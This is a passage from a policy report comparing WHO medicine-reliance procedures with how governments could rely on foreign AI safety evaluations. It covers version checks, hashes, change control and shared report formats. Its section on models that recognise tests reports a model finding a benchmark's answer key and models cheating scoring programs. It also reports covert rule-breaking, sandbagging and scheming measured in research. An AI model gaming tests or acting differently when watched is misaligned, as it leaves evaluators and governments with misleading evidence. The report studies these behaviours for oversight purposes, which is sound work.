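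WHO publishes the template letter that a drug company signs, so any regulator can read what it permits. AI institutes could easily do the same by including in their testing agreements the developer's consent to share the final report with governments that have signed a standard undertaking. A developer would probably agree to this more readily before the tests than after an embarrassing result.

### Trade secrets and findings that would help an attacker

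A confidentiality agreement can protect a trade secret reasonably well. If a regulator leaks a drug formula to a local manufacturer, the company harmed by the leak can complain, perhaps sue, and refuse to share anything else with that regulator. Confidentiality agreements should also work for an AI developer's training methods and an institute's unpublished test questions.

It works much less well for a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, or for a working attack on hospital software. A leak would harm people who had no part in the agreement, and no later penalty could undo that harm. The agreement also wouldn't bind a thief who broke into a ministry's email. The receiving government might even want to use the attack itself, whatever its AI unit had promised.

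The risk of a leak grows with the number of governments that receive a report. Suppose each government has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. If three governments hold the report, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 3%. If 65 hold it, the number of countries in the WHO procedure, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>65</sup>, or about 48%. An institute should not accept that risk for a report containing a working attack, though many companies would accept it for one containing an impurity limit.

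The relying government rarely needs the details of the attack. An institute can usually report the model version, the test conditions, the results and their limits without including the prompts and transcripts. WHO's rule on redacted sentences would suit any material left out of the report. The institute would mark each omission and describe what it had removed.

Removing the transcripts would prevent the relying government from checking whether the testers had read the model's answers correctly, so it would have to trust them more. An institute could let a visiting official read the transcripts on its own computers, as Singapore's regulator did when WHO's assessors came to see its files. Some findings also become safer to share over time. Once a developer has closed a gap in its safeguards, the prompt that exposed it has little practical use, unless the model's weights are public and people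 can keep running the old version.

### A hypothetical request for a full report

Suppose a country with a four-person AI unit wants to use an American company's model to answer citizens' questions about tax and benefits. The unit knows that Britain's institute tested the model before release, so it tries to follow the steps of the WHO procedure and asks for the full report before the ministry signs a contract.

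Consent would probably be hard to get, since the developer needs this contract much less than a drug company needs registration. The ministry might also be buying from a local software firm that has no right to release the developer's information. WHO's procedure covers this arrangement by requiring a letter from the company that holds the original approval. The ministry could require a similar letter in its tender, though it might lose some bidders.

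Even with the developer's letter, the institute would have to agree to share its assessment. Britain's offer to share its expertise may not extend to reports, and the institute would probably consult Washington about an American model. A reference authority in the WHO procedure has already stated its terms for sharing, whereas the unit would have to negotiate them from scratch. It might also find that the institute had written detailed notes for the developer but no report that an outsider could follow.

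The confidentiality undertaking would be easier, because the unit could adapt WHO's text in an afternoon and sign it if national law allowed it to keep a foreign report secret. The transfer could still fail, because four officials with ordinary government laptops would struggle to protect the working attacks in the report, and no equivalent of WHO runs a secure website for them to use. A version of the report without the attacks could go through the embassy.

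If the unit received that version, it could do most of the review today. It would compare the test conditions with the planned service and ask the supplier for a bridging report on local languages and tax rules. It could also try some questions of its own.

If the unit started its 90-day deadline only when the reports arrived, as WHO does, a developer or institute that never replied would leave the application open indefinitely. The unit should set a fixed date, after which the ministry either chooses another supplier or limits the model to general information, with no access to citizens' records.

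The unit could easily tell the institute that it had approved the model only for general questions, although nobody collects such notices for AI models as WHO does for medicines. The developer has no standing duty to tell this government about a change to the model or a newly discovered flaw, so the government could rely on getting such updates only if the contract required them.

The country could therefore do its part of the procedure now, but it cannot make the developer or the institute do theirs. It would do better to ask for the shorter version from the start, since that contains most of what it needs and gives them both less reason to refuse. A group of governments sending the same request, with the same undertaking already signed, would be harder to ignore.

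## Checking that the product is the same, and AI models that keep changing

A foreign review is only useful if the product a country is about to approve is the one the foreign reviewers assessed. A medicines regulator can usually confirm this from documents, although it has to keep checking as the product changes. A company can change an AI model overnight without users knowing, so a government that relied on someone else's tests would have to check far more often.

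### What counts as the same medicine

WHO expects the two products to match in form (such as a tablet or an injection), intended use and the quality of the inactive ingredients, as well as in composition, strength, manufacturing process and suppliers of the active ingredient. The results of the supporting studies and the conditions of use should match too. If something differs for a good reason, the manufacturer and the relying authority both assess whether the difference matters.

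For medicines that a stringent authority has approved, WHO's collaborative registration procedure requires the same manufacturing site, down to the block or unit. A second site, even one that meets good manufacturing standards, is acceptable only if the reference authority approved it for that medicine. The brand name and the language of the leaflet may differ. But in the procedure's branch for prequalified medicines, even a new pack size makes a medicine a different product, according to WHO's *FAQ* (2018), because WHO assessed the medicine in its final packaging.

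The regulator checks sameness mostly by comparing documents. The company declares that its product is identical to the approved one and comes from the same sites and sources. It also allows the regulator to discuss the product freely with the reference authority. If the company applied to the reference authority first, it must point out anything it has learned about the product since then. The regulator then compares the application with the summary the reference authority has endorsed. If the regulator suspects that an assessment report is not genuine, it can ask the reference authority to confirm the report.

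WHO advises against laboratory tests at this stage and recommends random sampling once the medicine is on sale. This is sensible because a company chooses the samples it sends with an application, whereas tablets from a pharmacy are the ones patients take. A chemist can measure what is in those tablets without the company's help. Most AI models can't be checked this way, because the buyer receives only the model's answers.

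### Changes after approval

Companies often change medicines after approval, for example by adding a factory or switching to a better laboratory test. WHO's *Multisource Generic FPPs*, which covers prequalified generics, sorts these changes into four classes by how much they could affect quality, safety or efficacy. WHO's *Variations to prequalified multisource (generic) finished pharmaceutical products* (2016) sets out the rules for each class. A company can make the least important changes and report them within 12 months. It must report the next class immediately after making the change. For a minor variation, it must apply first and can go ahead if WHO raises no issues within 60 days of acknowledging the application. For a major variation, it must wait for a letter of acceptance, and WHO's first review alone can take 90 days.

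The company starts with the lowest class and moves up until it finds one whose conditions the change meets. If the guidelines do not describe a change, it counts as major by default. WHO warns that several small changes may together belong in a higher class than any of them would alone.

National regulators then have to decide on the same changes, and many are slow. *A Global Industry Survey on Post-Approval Change Management and Use of Reliance* (Deavin, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) cites Pfizer's records of more than 790 manufacturing changes submitted across 97 countries. In 63% of the countries studied, it took at least two years for a change to reach a 90% chance of approval. Even improvements can be delayed. Under the European and WHO rules, a company can tighten a quality limit at once and tell the regulator afterwards, but only three of the 28 countries in the survey were as lenient.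 Drug companies want faster approvals, and their employees wrote the survey. The answers also came from industry staff rather than regulators.

A medicine can therefore exist in several approved versions at once, and a manufacturer may have to keep making an old version for countries that have not yet accepted the new one. Reliance could help, but only about a third of the countries in the survey had used it for changes.

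*Unleashing the Power of Reliance for Post-Approval Changes* (Mangia, Lin and colleagues, 2024), written by Roche employees, describes how the company invited 84 national regulators to rely on EMA's review of a major change to how it makes an antibody drug. Forty-eight agreed. Within a single week, Roche sent all of them the dossier that EMA had received. It also gave them EMA's final assessment report and EMA's questions to the company. To keep the product the same everywhere, Roche used one site, one process and one formulation worldwide. Thirty-eight of the regulators would normally have wanted extra national documents, but all of them accepted the European package. The plan allowed six and a half months instead of the usual two and a half years, and Roche's *faster medicines to patients through regulatory reliance* puts the actual time at six months.

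EMA has since supported many more of these pilots, with 48 reported by the end of July 2026 in its *Reliance for post-authorisation changes pilots*. They involved more than 100 regulators, and EMA reports that regulators approved 80% of changes in half the usual time. The evidence for the 80% figure is limited, because the review in EMA's *Regulators-Only Workshop on Reliance for Post-Approval Changes (PACs)* (2026) drew on nine finished pilots and eight that were still running. Regulators also volunteered to take part, and at least in Roche's case the company left out countries with complex local requirements. Still, the pilots show that dozens of regulators can follow the same change at roughly the same time if they all get the same file.

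WHO has a simpler arrangement for countries that do not regulate a particular kind of change to a prequalified medicine. It posts its decision on a secure website and assumes the national regulator agrees unless it objects within 30 days. This keeps the national and prequalified versions the same, but an understaffed office could consent to changes that nobody there has read. If the two versions come to differ, WHO takes the product off its list of medicines registered through the procedure.

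### What would have to match for an AI model

A government could define sameness for AI in a similar way. The definition would include intended use, as it does for medicines, along with the technical parts in this table.

| Part | What it is | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds | The company serves a compressed copy to save money |
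| Fine-tuning | Further training for a particular purpose, which alters the weights | A supplier trains the model on old tax rulings and weakens its refusals by accident |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | The developer tells the model to give shorter answers, and it drops warnings |
| Safeguards | Filters, refusals and access limits | The developer relaxes a chemistry filter after complaints from teachers |
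| Tools | Software that the model can operate | A model that could only read records gets permission to edit them |
| Test harness | The software and settings the evaluators used | The ministry lets the model work for hours, but the evaluators stopped it after ten minutes |

The test harness is not part of the product, but it has to resemble the real service.

A model's name may reveal little about these parts. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. A finding about what the underlying model knows should apply to both, but a finding about what it refuses to do applies only to the version tested. The British institute has also tested models without their classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse), so what it tested in those cases differs from the ordinary version a ministry would buy. An evaluation report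 should therefore list the safeguards active in each test.

Companies have also presented one version and released another. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's score on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one Meta released. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer.

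In the same month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. OpenAI later said its pre-release tests had not specifically measured flattery. A month later xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In both cases, a government relying on an evaluation from the previous week would have had accurate results for a version that was no longer in use.

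Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that third parties can freely modify and retrain models whose weights are public, which makes the models' origins harder to trace. A local firm might sell a ministry a retrained copy under the original name. But public weights also make sameness easier to guarantee for a ministry with the staff to run the model, because it can download the weights and keep exactly the same version on its own computers for as long as it likes.

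### A 90-day decision and a seven-week lead

The collaborative procedure gives a regulator 90 days, or about 13 weeks, to decide. Between February 2024 and June 2026, models led Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests, for a median of about seven weeks. If a government took the full 90 days to decide on the leading model, two others could easily overtake it in that time. If the reference authority and the company also took all the time the procedure allows them before the application arrives, the whole process would last about 30 weeks, long enough for the lead to change four times.

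The problem is less serious for most purchases than this comparison suggests. A tax office does not need the most capable model, and a model that was good enough in March should still be good enough in October if nobody has changed it. The office does need to know how long the tested version will stay available. Developers retire old versions, and the office might then have to move to a new one before anyone has evaluated it for the same use. A contract can reduce this risk by guaranteeing access to the tested version for a year, with several months' notice before access ends.

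Speed matters much more when a government uses evaluations as a warning about attackers. Criminals can switch to the newest model as soon as they have access, so a report that arrives after 30 weeks may describe an ability they have been using for months. For this purpose, a government should prefer an early summary to a complete report.

Safeguards and system prompts can change even faster, within hours. Reviewers could not approve every such change beforehand, and they should not try, because a developer that finds a dangerous gap in a filter should close it the same day.

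### Version names, hashes and tests for a swapped model

The simplest remedy is a precise version name. Several developers offer business customers dated versions of their models and promise not to alter them. An evaluation report can name the dated version, and the ministry can specify it in the contract. But this relies on the developer's promise, and the version name may not cover filters that run outside the model.

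A hash is harder to fake, because altering even one number in a file produces a completely different hash. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. An institute could publish the hash of the weights it tested, with a digital signature to prove that it came from the institute. A government that had downloaded the weights could calculate their hash in a few minutes and compare the two.

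A hash helps much less when a model runs only on the developer's computers, because the government has no file to check. The developer could send the correct hash and still run a different model. An auditor with access to the servers could check that the two match, and special hardware can in principle certify which files a computer has loaded, but a small state would then be relying on the auditor or the hardware company too. A hash is also stricter than WHO's standard of "essentially the same", because it detects any change to the file but can't show whether the change is harmless.

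A government can also test the model's behaviour by sending the service a fixed set of questions when it approves the model and again every week. Ong and colleagues note that language models can give different answers to the same question even at settings meant to remove randomness, so a single changed answer means little and the government has to compare the share of correct answers. Suppose the model gets 95 out of 100 tax questions right in March and 80 in April. If the errors are independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand times, so the government should ask the supplier what has changed. A fall from 95 to 92 could easily be chance, and the government would need many more questions to tell whether the model had got worse.

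Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of Stanford University used a more sensitive version of this method to test 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared the services' answers with answers from the weights that Meta had released, and eleven of the services differed. This shows that outsiders can detect such differences without access to a provider's servers. It does not prove that anyone meant to deceive customers, because a provider may have compressed or retrained the model.

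The Stanford researchers could do this because the original weights were public. For a closed model, the institute would have to collect a few thousand answers to harmless questions during its evaluation and share them with relying governments for comparison. This would be cheap, and the answers would contain nothing that could help an attacker. But the comparison works only if the institute also questions the model with its ordinary safeguards on. The comparison would also miss a change that affects only rare requests, such as a filter that has stopped blocking questions about nerve agents. A relying government could send a few such requests itself, but it would need the developer's permission and staff who could judge the answers.

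### Deciding in advance which changes need new tests

WHO's four classes would be a good starting point for AI contracts. A supplier could correct a spelling mistake in the system prompt and mention it in an annual report. It could close a gap in a filter immediately and notify the ministry the same day. New weights, new tools or a weaker filter would have to wait for new tests. WHO's default would be especially useful, because nobody can list every way an AI service might change, and a supplier should not benefit from making a change that nobody listed.

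The ministry cannot copy the medicines classes directly, though. Tightening a quality limit on a drug rarely hurts patients, but a stricter filter on a medical chatbot might stop it answering a nurse's question about an overdose. The ministry should therefore rerun its own questions even after a change the supplier calls a safety improvement.

Small changes can also add up. American device makers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one, which may itself have been cleared the same way. After several rounds, a device may differ greatly from the one that reviewers first examined closely, a result Ong and colleagues call "predicate creep". They warn that the same could happen with language models if companies present fine-tuning and similar changes as low-risk adjustments to the same base model. A relying government should compare each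 new version with the one the institute tested, rather than with the previous version.

Medicines regulators can also agree to a change before the company makes it. Under a post-approval change management protocol, the authority approves how the company will test the change, and then needs less time to review the results. Deavin and colleagues looked for these protocols in nine countries outside the United States, Europe and Japan and found them only in Brazil. One likely obstacle is that countries may have to change their laws before an authority can give the results a lighter review.

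The US FDA goes further for medical devices that contain AI. Under a law passed in 2022, it can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might promise to retrain it every six months and release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of scans, without raising more false alarms.

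Such a plan works well for a tumour detector because everyone knows what the device is for and how to measure whether it has got worse. It could also work for a chatbot that answers tax questions. It would be much weaker for a frontier model as a whole, since a new version may gain abilities that nobody thought to include in the plan. A plan for the model could at most commit the developer to repeating its dangerous-capability evaluations before each major release.

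A tax chatbot also depends on a base model that its supplier may not control, and Ong and colleagues list the effect of base model changes as an unsolved problem for medical devices. WHO has a similar problem when a medicine maker buys its active ingredient from another company. It requires the ingredient's manufacturer to tell every medicine maker it supplies about changes, and in many cases the medicine maker must then apply to WHO. A government could require the same of its chatbot supplier, which would then need the model's developer to promise to tell it about changes. A local software firm might struggle to get that promise from a large American company, but it could at least buy a version of the model identified by its date.

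Without anyone's permission, a government could repeat its own questions, control which tools a model uses and, if it has the weights, calculate hashes. It could not see the weights or hidden instructions of a model that runs on the developer's servers, so it would depend on the developer to report changes to them and to follow any agreed plan. WHO's definition of sameness therefore applies quite well to AI models, but the way medicines regulators verify sameness works fully only for models that a government runs itself. For other models, the government should treat a foreign evaluation as out of date as soon as the model's answers to the government's own questions clearly change, and cut the model's access to citizens' records until the supplier has explained why.

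## Common technical standards for drug dossiers and for AI tests

A regulator can use another authority's report much more easily if both work from similar evidence arranged in the same way. Medicines regulators have spent 36 years agreeing on common standards for this, mostly through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose membership once determined which regulators counted as stringent. AI evaluators have barely started, and in 2026 the same model could get very different scores on the same test.

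### What ICH harmonised

Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan set up ICH in 1990, according to the FDA. Companies that wanted to sell a drug in all three places sometimes had to repeat animal studies or trials because the rules differed. ICH aimed to prevent this without making medicines less safe.

By 2020 ICH had more than 60 guidelines. *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process* (Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy, 2020) counted 23 on quality, 14 on safety, 21 on efficacy and six that cut across these subjects. ICH uses "safety" mostly for laboratory and animal studies and "efficacy" for trials in people. The quality guideline Q1, for example, covers stability testing, in which a manufacturer stores samples at set temperatures and humidities and tests them at intervals to work out the shelf life. Regulators in several countries can use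 the same results. ICH also produced MedDRA, a dictionary of medical terms that puts "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" under one heading when companies report side effects.

Some of these agreements were compromises. For long toxicity studies in non-rodents, usually dogs, American reviewers had wanted twelve months and Europeans accepted six, so ICH settled on nine. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed have argued that ICH relaxed some safety testing in this way while presenting the changes as scientific progress. Their concern is reasonable, since companies save money on shorter studies and help draft the guidelines.

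ICH's formal procedure has five steps, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes it:

1. A working group of experts from regulators and industry drafts a technical document by consensus.
2. ICH's assembly confirms that there is enough scientific agreement, and the regulators adopt the text as a draft guideline.
3. Each region holds a consultation, and the group revises the draft.
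4. The regulators adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

Industry therefore helps write a guideline, but only regulators can adopt it. The process is slow. ICH issued a draft revision of Q1, its guideline on stability testing, in April 2025 and the final version on 26 November 2026 (RAPS, *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*, 2026). In June 2019, it decided to revise its guideline on clinical trials, and it adopted the last part seven years later, in June 2026 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, 2026).

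Newcomers can adopt ICH's standards faster than ICH can write them. To join, a regulator must already apply at least three guidelines, on stability, the manufacture of active ingredients and clinical trials (SBE News, 2025). The same article reported that Nigeria and South Africa had become members. Hong Kong became the 20th regulatory member in November 2026, after three years as an observer. Its government had once expected the process to take eight to ten years (*HK joins int'l drug standards body* (2026)).

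### The Common Technical Document

After regulators had agreed on much of the evidence they required, companies still had to arrange it differently for each of them. Japan required a summary called the *Gaiyo*, Europe required expert reports, and the FDA had its own format. In November 2000, ICH agreed on a single format, the Common Technical Document. EMA's *ICH guideline M4 (R4) on common technical document (CTD)* (2021) sets it out in five modules.

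Module 1 holds local documents such as application forms and the proposed label, and each regulator decides what goes in it. The other four are the same everywhere. Module 2 contains summaries and overviews, module 3 the data on quality, module 4 the reports of laboratory and animal studies, and module 5 the reports of trials in people. ICH also recommended 12-point Times New Roman and margins that fit both A4 and American paper.

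The Common Technical Document gives each part of a drug dossier a fixed section number. Stability data for the finished product go in section 3.2.P.8, so a reviewer in Ottawa can find them as quickly as one in Tokyo. If one reviewer's report questions a result in that section, the other can turn to the same page of the dossier. By early 2025 at least ten countries and the EU accepted an electronic version of the document, and many required it, according to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*.

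The format does not specify which studies a company should do, and a well-organised dossier can still contain poor evidence. ICH is still revising the format's quality module, and the comments on its draft filled 145 pages (*ICH M4Q(R2)* (2026)).

### Why regulators trust data from elsewhere

Good laboratory practice, which the OECD's chemicals scheme also requires, covers laboratory and animal studies. One named person, the study director, is responsible for each study, and quality assurance staff who did not work on it check that the team followed the plan. The laboratory keeps its raw data, so an inspector can trace a figure in the report back to a notebook entry or a tissue slide.

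Good clinical practice does something similar for trials in people, and also protects the participants. They must give informed consent, and an ethics committee must approve the trial. The hospital keeps the original patient records, and staff working for the company compare at least some of these records with the data the company will submit. If a regulator in Pretoria receives results from a hospital in Poland, it knows what records should exist and can ask to see them.

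Countries have brought ICH's clinical guideline into their own law in different ways. In Britain, its principles have been legally binding since 28 April 2026, and the law refers to them "as amended from time to time" (MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines*). Parliament therefore does not have to act when ICH revises them, but it gives up some control over British law. China issued its own shorter rules, which took effect in September 2026 and leave much of the operational detail to ICH. Under these rules, the company that sponsors a trial remains responsible even for work it outsources (Mondaq's *China Revises Good Clinical Practice Rules* (2026)).

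Neither kind of good practice guarantees a useful study. For example, a trial can follow every rule but compare the new drug with a treatment that nobody uses any more.

WHO says that common standards make reliance easier and that different standards of evidence can be a barrier. But it adds that such differences do not prevent reliance, particularly for an authority with limited capacity, as long as the reference authority's standards are at least as high as its own.

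A government with no AI testers or test standards of its own can use a careful British report now, without waiting for a global agreement. Comparing two reports, perhaps on two models it might buy, is harder because the government cannot tell whether the models differ or only the tests do.

### One AI model with several scores

METR, one of the private evaluators that OpenAI has invited into its laboratories, estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR put this "time horizon" for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

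If a model cheats by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, an evaluator can count the run as a failure or a success, or leave it out. Depending on the choice, METR's figure ranges from a day and a half of work to almost seven weeks, a factor of roughly 24. METR did not consider the figures robust, and a government that saw only one of them could easily be misled.

Drug trials have a similar problem with patients who stop taking the drug or switch to another one, because the result can depend heavily on how statisticians count them. In 2019 ICH added a section, E9(R1), to its statistics guideline, under which companies should specify beforehand how they will treat such events. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule for cheating straight away, even if they disagree about how to score it.

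The choice of test harness can change a model's score substantially. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models. The higher figure may be a better guide to what could be done by a capable attacker, who would use the best tools available.

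Sometimes the test is faulty. SWE-bench Pro measures whether a model can solve problems in real software projects. OpenAI audited its public tasks and judged about 30% of them to be broken. For instance, a task's automatic check may reject a correct solution. If all the broken tasks had this fault, a perfect programmer would score only about 70%. OpenAI sells models that are ranked on the benchmark, so somebody else should repeat the audit.

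### Models that recognise a test

Better harnesses and repaired tasks would not solve evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several recent cases. In one that Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. It noticed that the questions looked like benchmark questions, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it.

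Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers looked for this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. They applied it to tests and to real conversations that users had agreed to share. The text suggested that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding. The figure for real conversations was below 1%. The translation may sometimes be wrong, though, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily act differently.

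OpenAI and Apollo Research examined whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more aware that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested in the model's written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts.

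Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model noticing that it was being tested. This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's, because the researchers changed the model's reasoning and saw its behaviour change. But the scenarios were artificial, so the experiment does not show how often the model would act covertly in ordinary use.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define an "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the evaluator accepts rates up to 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, so the model exceeds the limit despite appearing to meet it.

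To detect this, the evaluator has to run the same tasks in both kinds of condition and compare the results, because repeating the test more often would not reveal it. This comparison is the core of an audit that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose. They applied the audit to three published incidents but ran no new experiments. One weakness of the audit is that a model may also recognise an imitation of ordinary use.

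A relying government should therefore give more weight to findings that a model can do something dangerous than to findings that it can't or won't. If an institute reports that a model broke into a simulated network, the model has that ability, whether or not it detected the test. A report that a model never tried to deceive anyone, or that it failed at a dangerous task, is much weaker evidence, because the model may have detected the test and held back.

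Medicines have no close counterpart to this. A tablet works the same way inside a trial as outside it, although people do not always behave the same way. Patients who expect a drug to help often feel better, and trial volunteers may take their tablets more reliably than other patients. Researchers deal with expectations by blinding the trial, so that neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug. AI evaluators would have to blind the model, so that it cannot distinguish a test from ordinary use, and this will probably get harder as models improve.

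### Existing work on common methods

The AI institutes have so far agreed mostly on general principles. In November 2024, members of their international network said that risk assessments should be transparent, comprehensive and reproducible, among other things. They have also run some tests together, which is a more direct way to discover where their methods differ.

A January 2026 draft from NIST, the American standards agency, gives more practical advice on how to choose an automated benchmark, run it and report the result. The advice is voluntary, and it does not cover experts' long, improvised attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which are often the most informative part of an evaluation.

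The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Like the quality management standard for medical device makers, it covers a company's procedures, so a certificate shows that the procedures are suitable but not how any of the company's models performed. ISO and IEC are also working on a series of documents about testing AI.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a dossier. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a Model Report when they release one of the most powerful models. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Other governments may see only a published summary of the report.

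Researchers have proposed templates too. STREAM, which Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, lists what a developer should report about chemical and biological tests, such as how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model and how well people did on the same questions. Dave and colleagues mention a proposal by private evaluators for minimum conditions on access, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should withdraw.

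*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides templates for safety cases, in which a developer makes a claim, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain attack, then presents the evidence and explains why it supports the claim. Lee and colleagues complain that two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim", which makes their conclusions hard to compare. They illustrate their method with a government system for evaluating tenders, which is close to what many relying governments would want to buy.

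### A first common dossier for AI

The easiest place to start is probably a common format for reports, before anyone agrees on a common set of tests. The EU's Model Report could become the developer's part of the dossier, because several leading developers have already promised to write one. Evaluators could build their part from NIST's draft and a template like STREAM. The five modules of the drug dossier would carry over fairly well:

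| Drug dossier | AI dossier | Who would write it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local documents | Intended use, local languages, and what the model may do | The supplier, to the buyer's requirements |
| 2. Summaries | A short safety case, and the evaluator's own view of it | The developer and the evaluator |
| 3. Quality | Exact model version, safeguards and policy on updates | The developer |
| 4. Laboratory and animal studies | Dangerous-capability evaluations, with the harness, the time spent, the rule for cheating and any signs that the model recognised the test | An AI institute or private evaluator |
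| 5. Trials in people | Trials of the model in the intended service, with real users | The supplier and the buyer |

ICH harmonised much of the required evidence before it agreed on a format for submitting it. This worked because methods for testing a tablet's shelf life change slowly. AI methods change too fast for a process that takes years. When ICH decided in June 2019 to revise its clinical trials guideline, OpenAI had not yet released the full version of GPT-2.

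The main objection to a common format is that it could make very different tests look comparable. An official might see 40% in one report and 60% in another, and buy the wrong model. Officials can already make that mistake, and a common format would make it easier to notice. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would appear in the same section, each next to its rule for handling cheating, and an official who saw that the harness field was blank would know to ask about it.

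The AI institutes could borrow ICH's division of work. Developers would help draft the format, since they know what information exists, but only public bodies would adopt it, and they should revise it every year. A government that wants to buy an AI system this year can put the five headings into its next tender without waiting for the format to be adopted, and ask bidders to fill in what they can.

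## Groups of regulators that share the work, and joint AI testing

A relying authority normally waits until the reference authority has finished its review. Regulators can also review a medicine together while the application is still open. In work-sharing, they divide the dossier, and in information-sharing, each does its own review but they compare their findings. AI institutes have tested models together since 2024, though for a different purpose.

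### How a joint review runs

The Access Consortium is made up of the medium-sized regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A company that wants a joint review must apply to at least two of them at about the same time, with the same scientific data if possible. In its *Operational Procedures* (2021), the consortium asks companies to announce their plans at least three months ahead so that the agencies can agree who does what.

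The agencies divide a new medicine along the modules of the Common Technical Document. If three take part, one might review the data on quality, another the laboratory and animal studies, and the third the trials in people. Each agency handles its own module of local documents. Under the standard timetable, a company that takes 30 days to answer questions can expect roughly the following:

| Day | Step |
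|---|---|
| 0 | The agencies accept the application, after 30 to 45 days of checking that it is complete |
| 90 | Each agency finishes its report and shares it with the others |
| 120 | The company receives one combined list of questions |
| 150 | The company answers |
| 175 | The agencies exchange updated reports |
| 195 | They finalise the reports, or send a second list of questions |
| 300 | Each country makes its own decision |

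The peer review between days 90 and 115 is probably the most important step. The other agencies read each report, look things up in the dossier and suggest further questions. They can also do extra work if their national rules require it. The combined list includes questions from the whole group and country-specific ones, which carry a prefix such as A for Australia or CH for Switzerland.

Each agency then consults its own experts, settles the label and decides whether to approve the medicine. One agency's refusal does not affect the others, so Canada could refuse a medicine that Switzerland approves, even though both used the same reports. If the agencies cannot agree about a serious problem with the data, they can ask for more information and review the issue further.

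### How much the Access Consortium has reviewed

Four of the regulators formed the consortium in 2007, but work-sharing on new medicines began only about ten years later. Britain joined in 2020. *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries* counted 12 completed reviews by July 2021. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) reports 60 new active substances approved by the end of 2023. That figure may count a drug once for each country that approved it, which is hard to check because the consortium has no single public list.

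Switzerland approved 40 medicines with new active substances in 2025, eight of them through Access, up from five the year before, according to Swissmedic's *Authorisations of human medicinal products with a new active substance* (2026). Eight of the 109 new uses it approved for existing medicines also went through Access. MHRA's *Access, new active substance and biosimilar work sharing initiatives* lists 13 British approvals between May 2022 and October 2025, eight of them for new medicines. These agencies therefore share work regularly, but they still review most medicines in other ways.

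One reason is that companies may leave out Access members that want much more manufacturing data than others, or avoid the scheme altogether. Skerritt and colleagues add that drug companies organise their regulatory staff by region, which makes it awkward to deal with a group spread over four continents. Two of the three authors work for the drug company Eli Lilly, so they know these problems first-hand but also have an interest in lighter requirements.

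The consortium has not admitted a new member since Britain joined. Skerritt and colleagues think a large expansion may not be feasible for now, because many regulators work in other languages or have too few staff to take on a share of the work. They suggest admitting observers instead. The existing members are building a shared digital platform for joint reviews, according to MHRA's *Access Consortium sets 2026 priorities to accelerate work-sharing and improve patient access* (2026).

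### Project Orbis

The US FDA runs Project Orbis, which covers cancer medicines. It started the project in May 2019 with Australia and Canada. The FDA's *Project Orbis* now also lists Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as partners.

Orbis is mostly a way for agencies to share information. Each does its own review, but they hold regular calls, and the FDA shares its analysis of the data. An agency that wants to question the company normally shows its questions to the others first, which reduces duplication. The company has to sign a letter for each agency, allowing the FDA to share information about that particular application.

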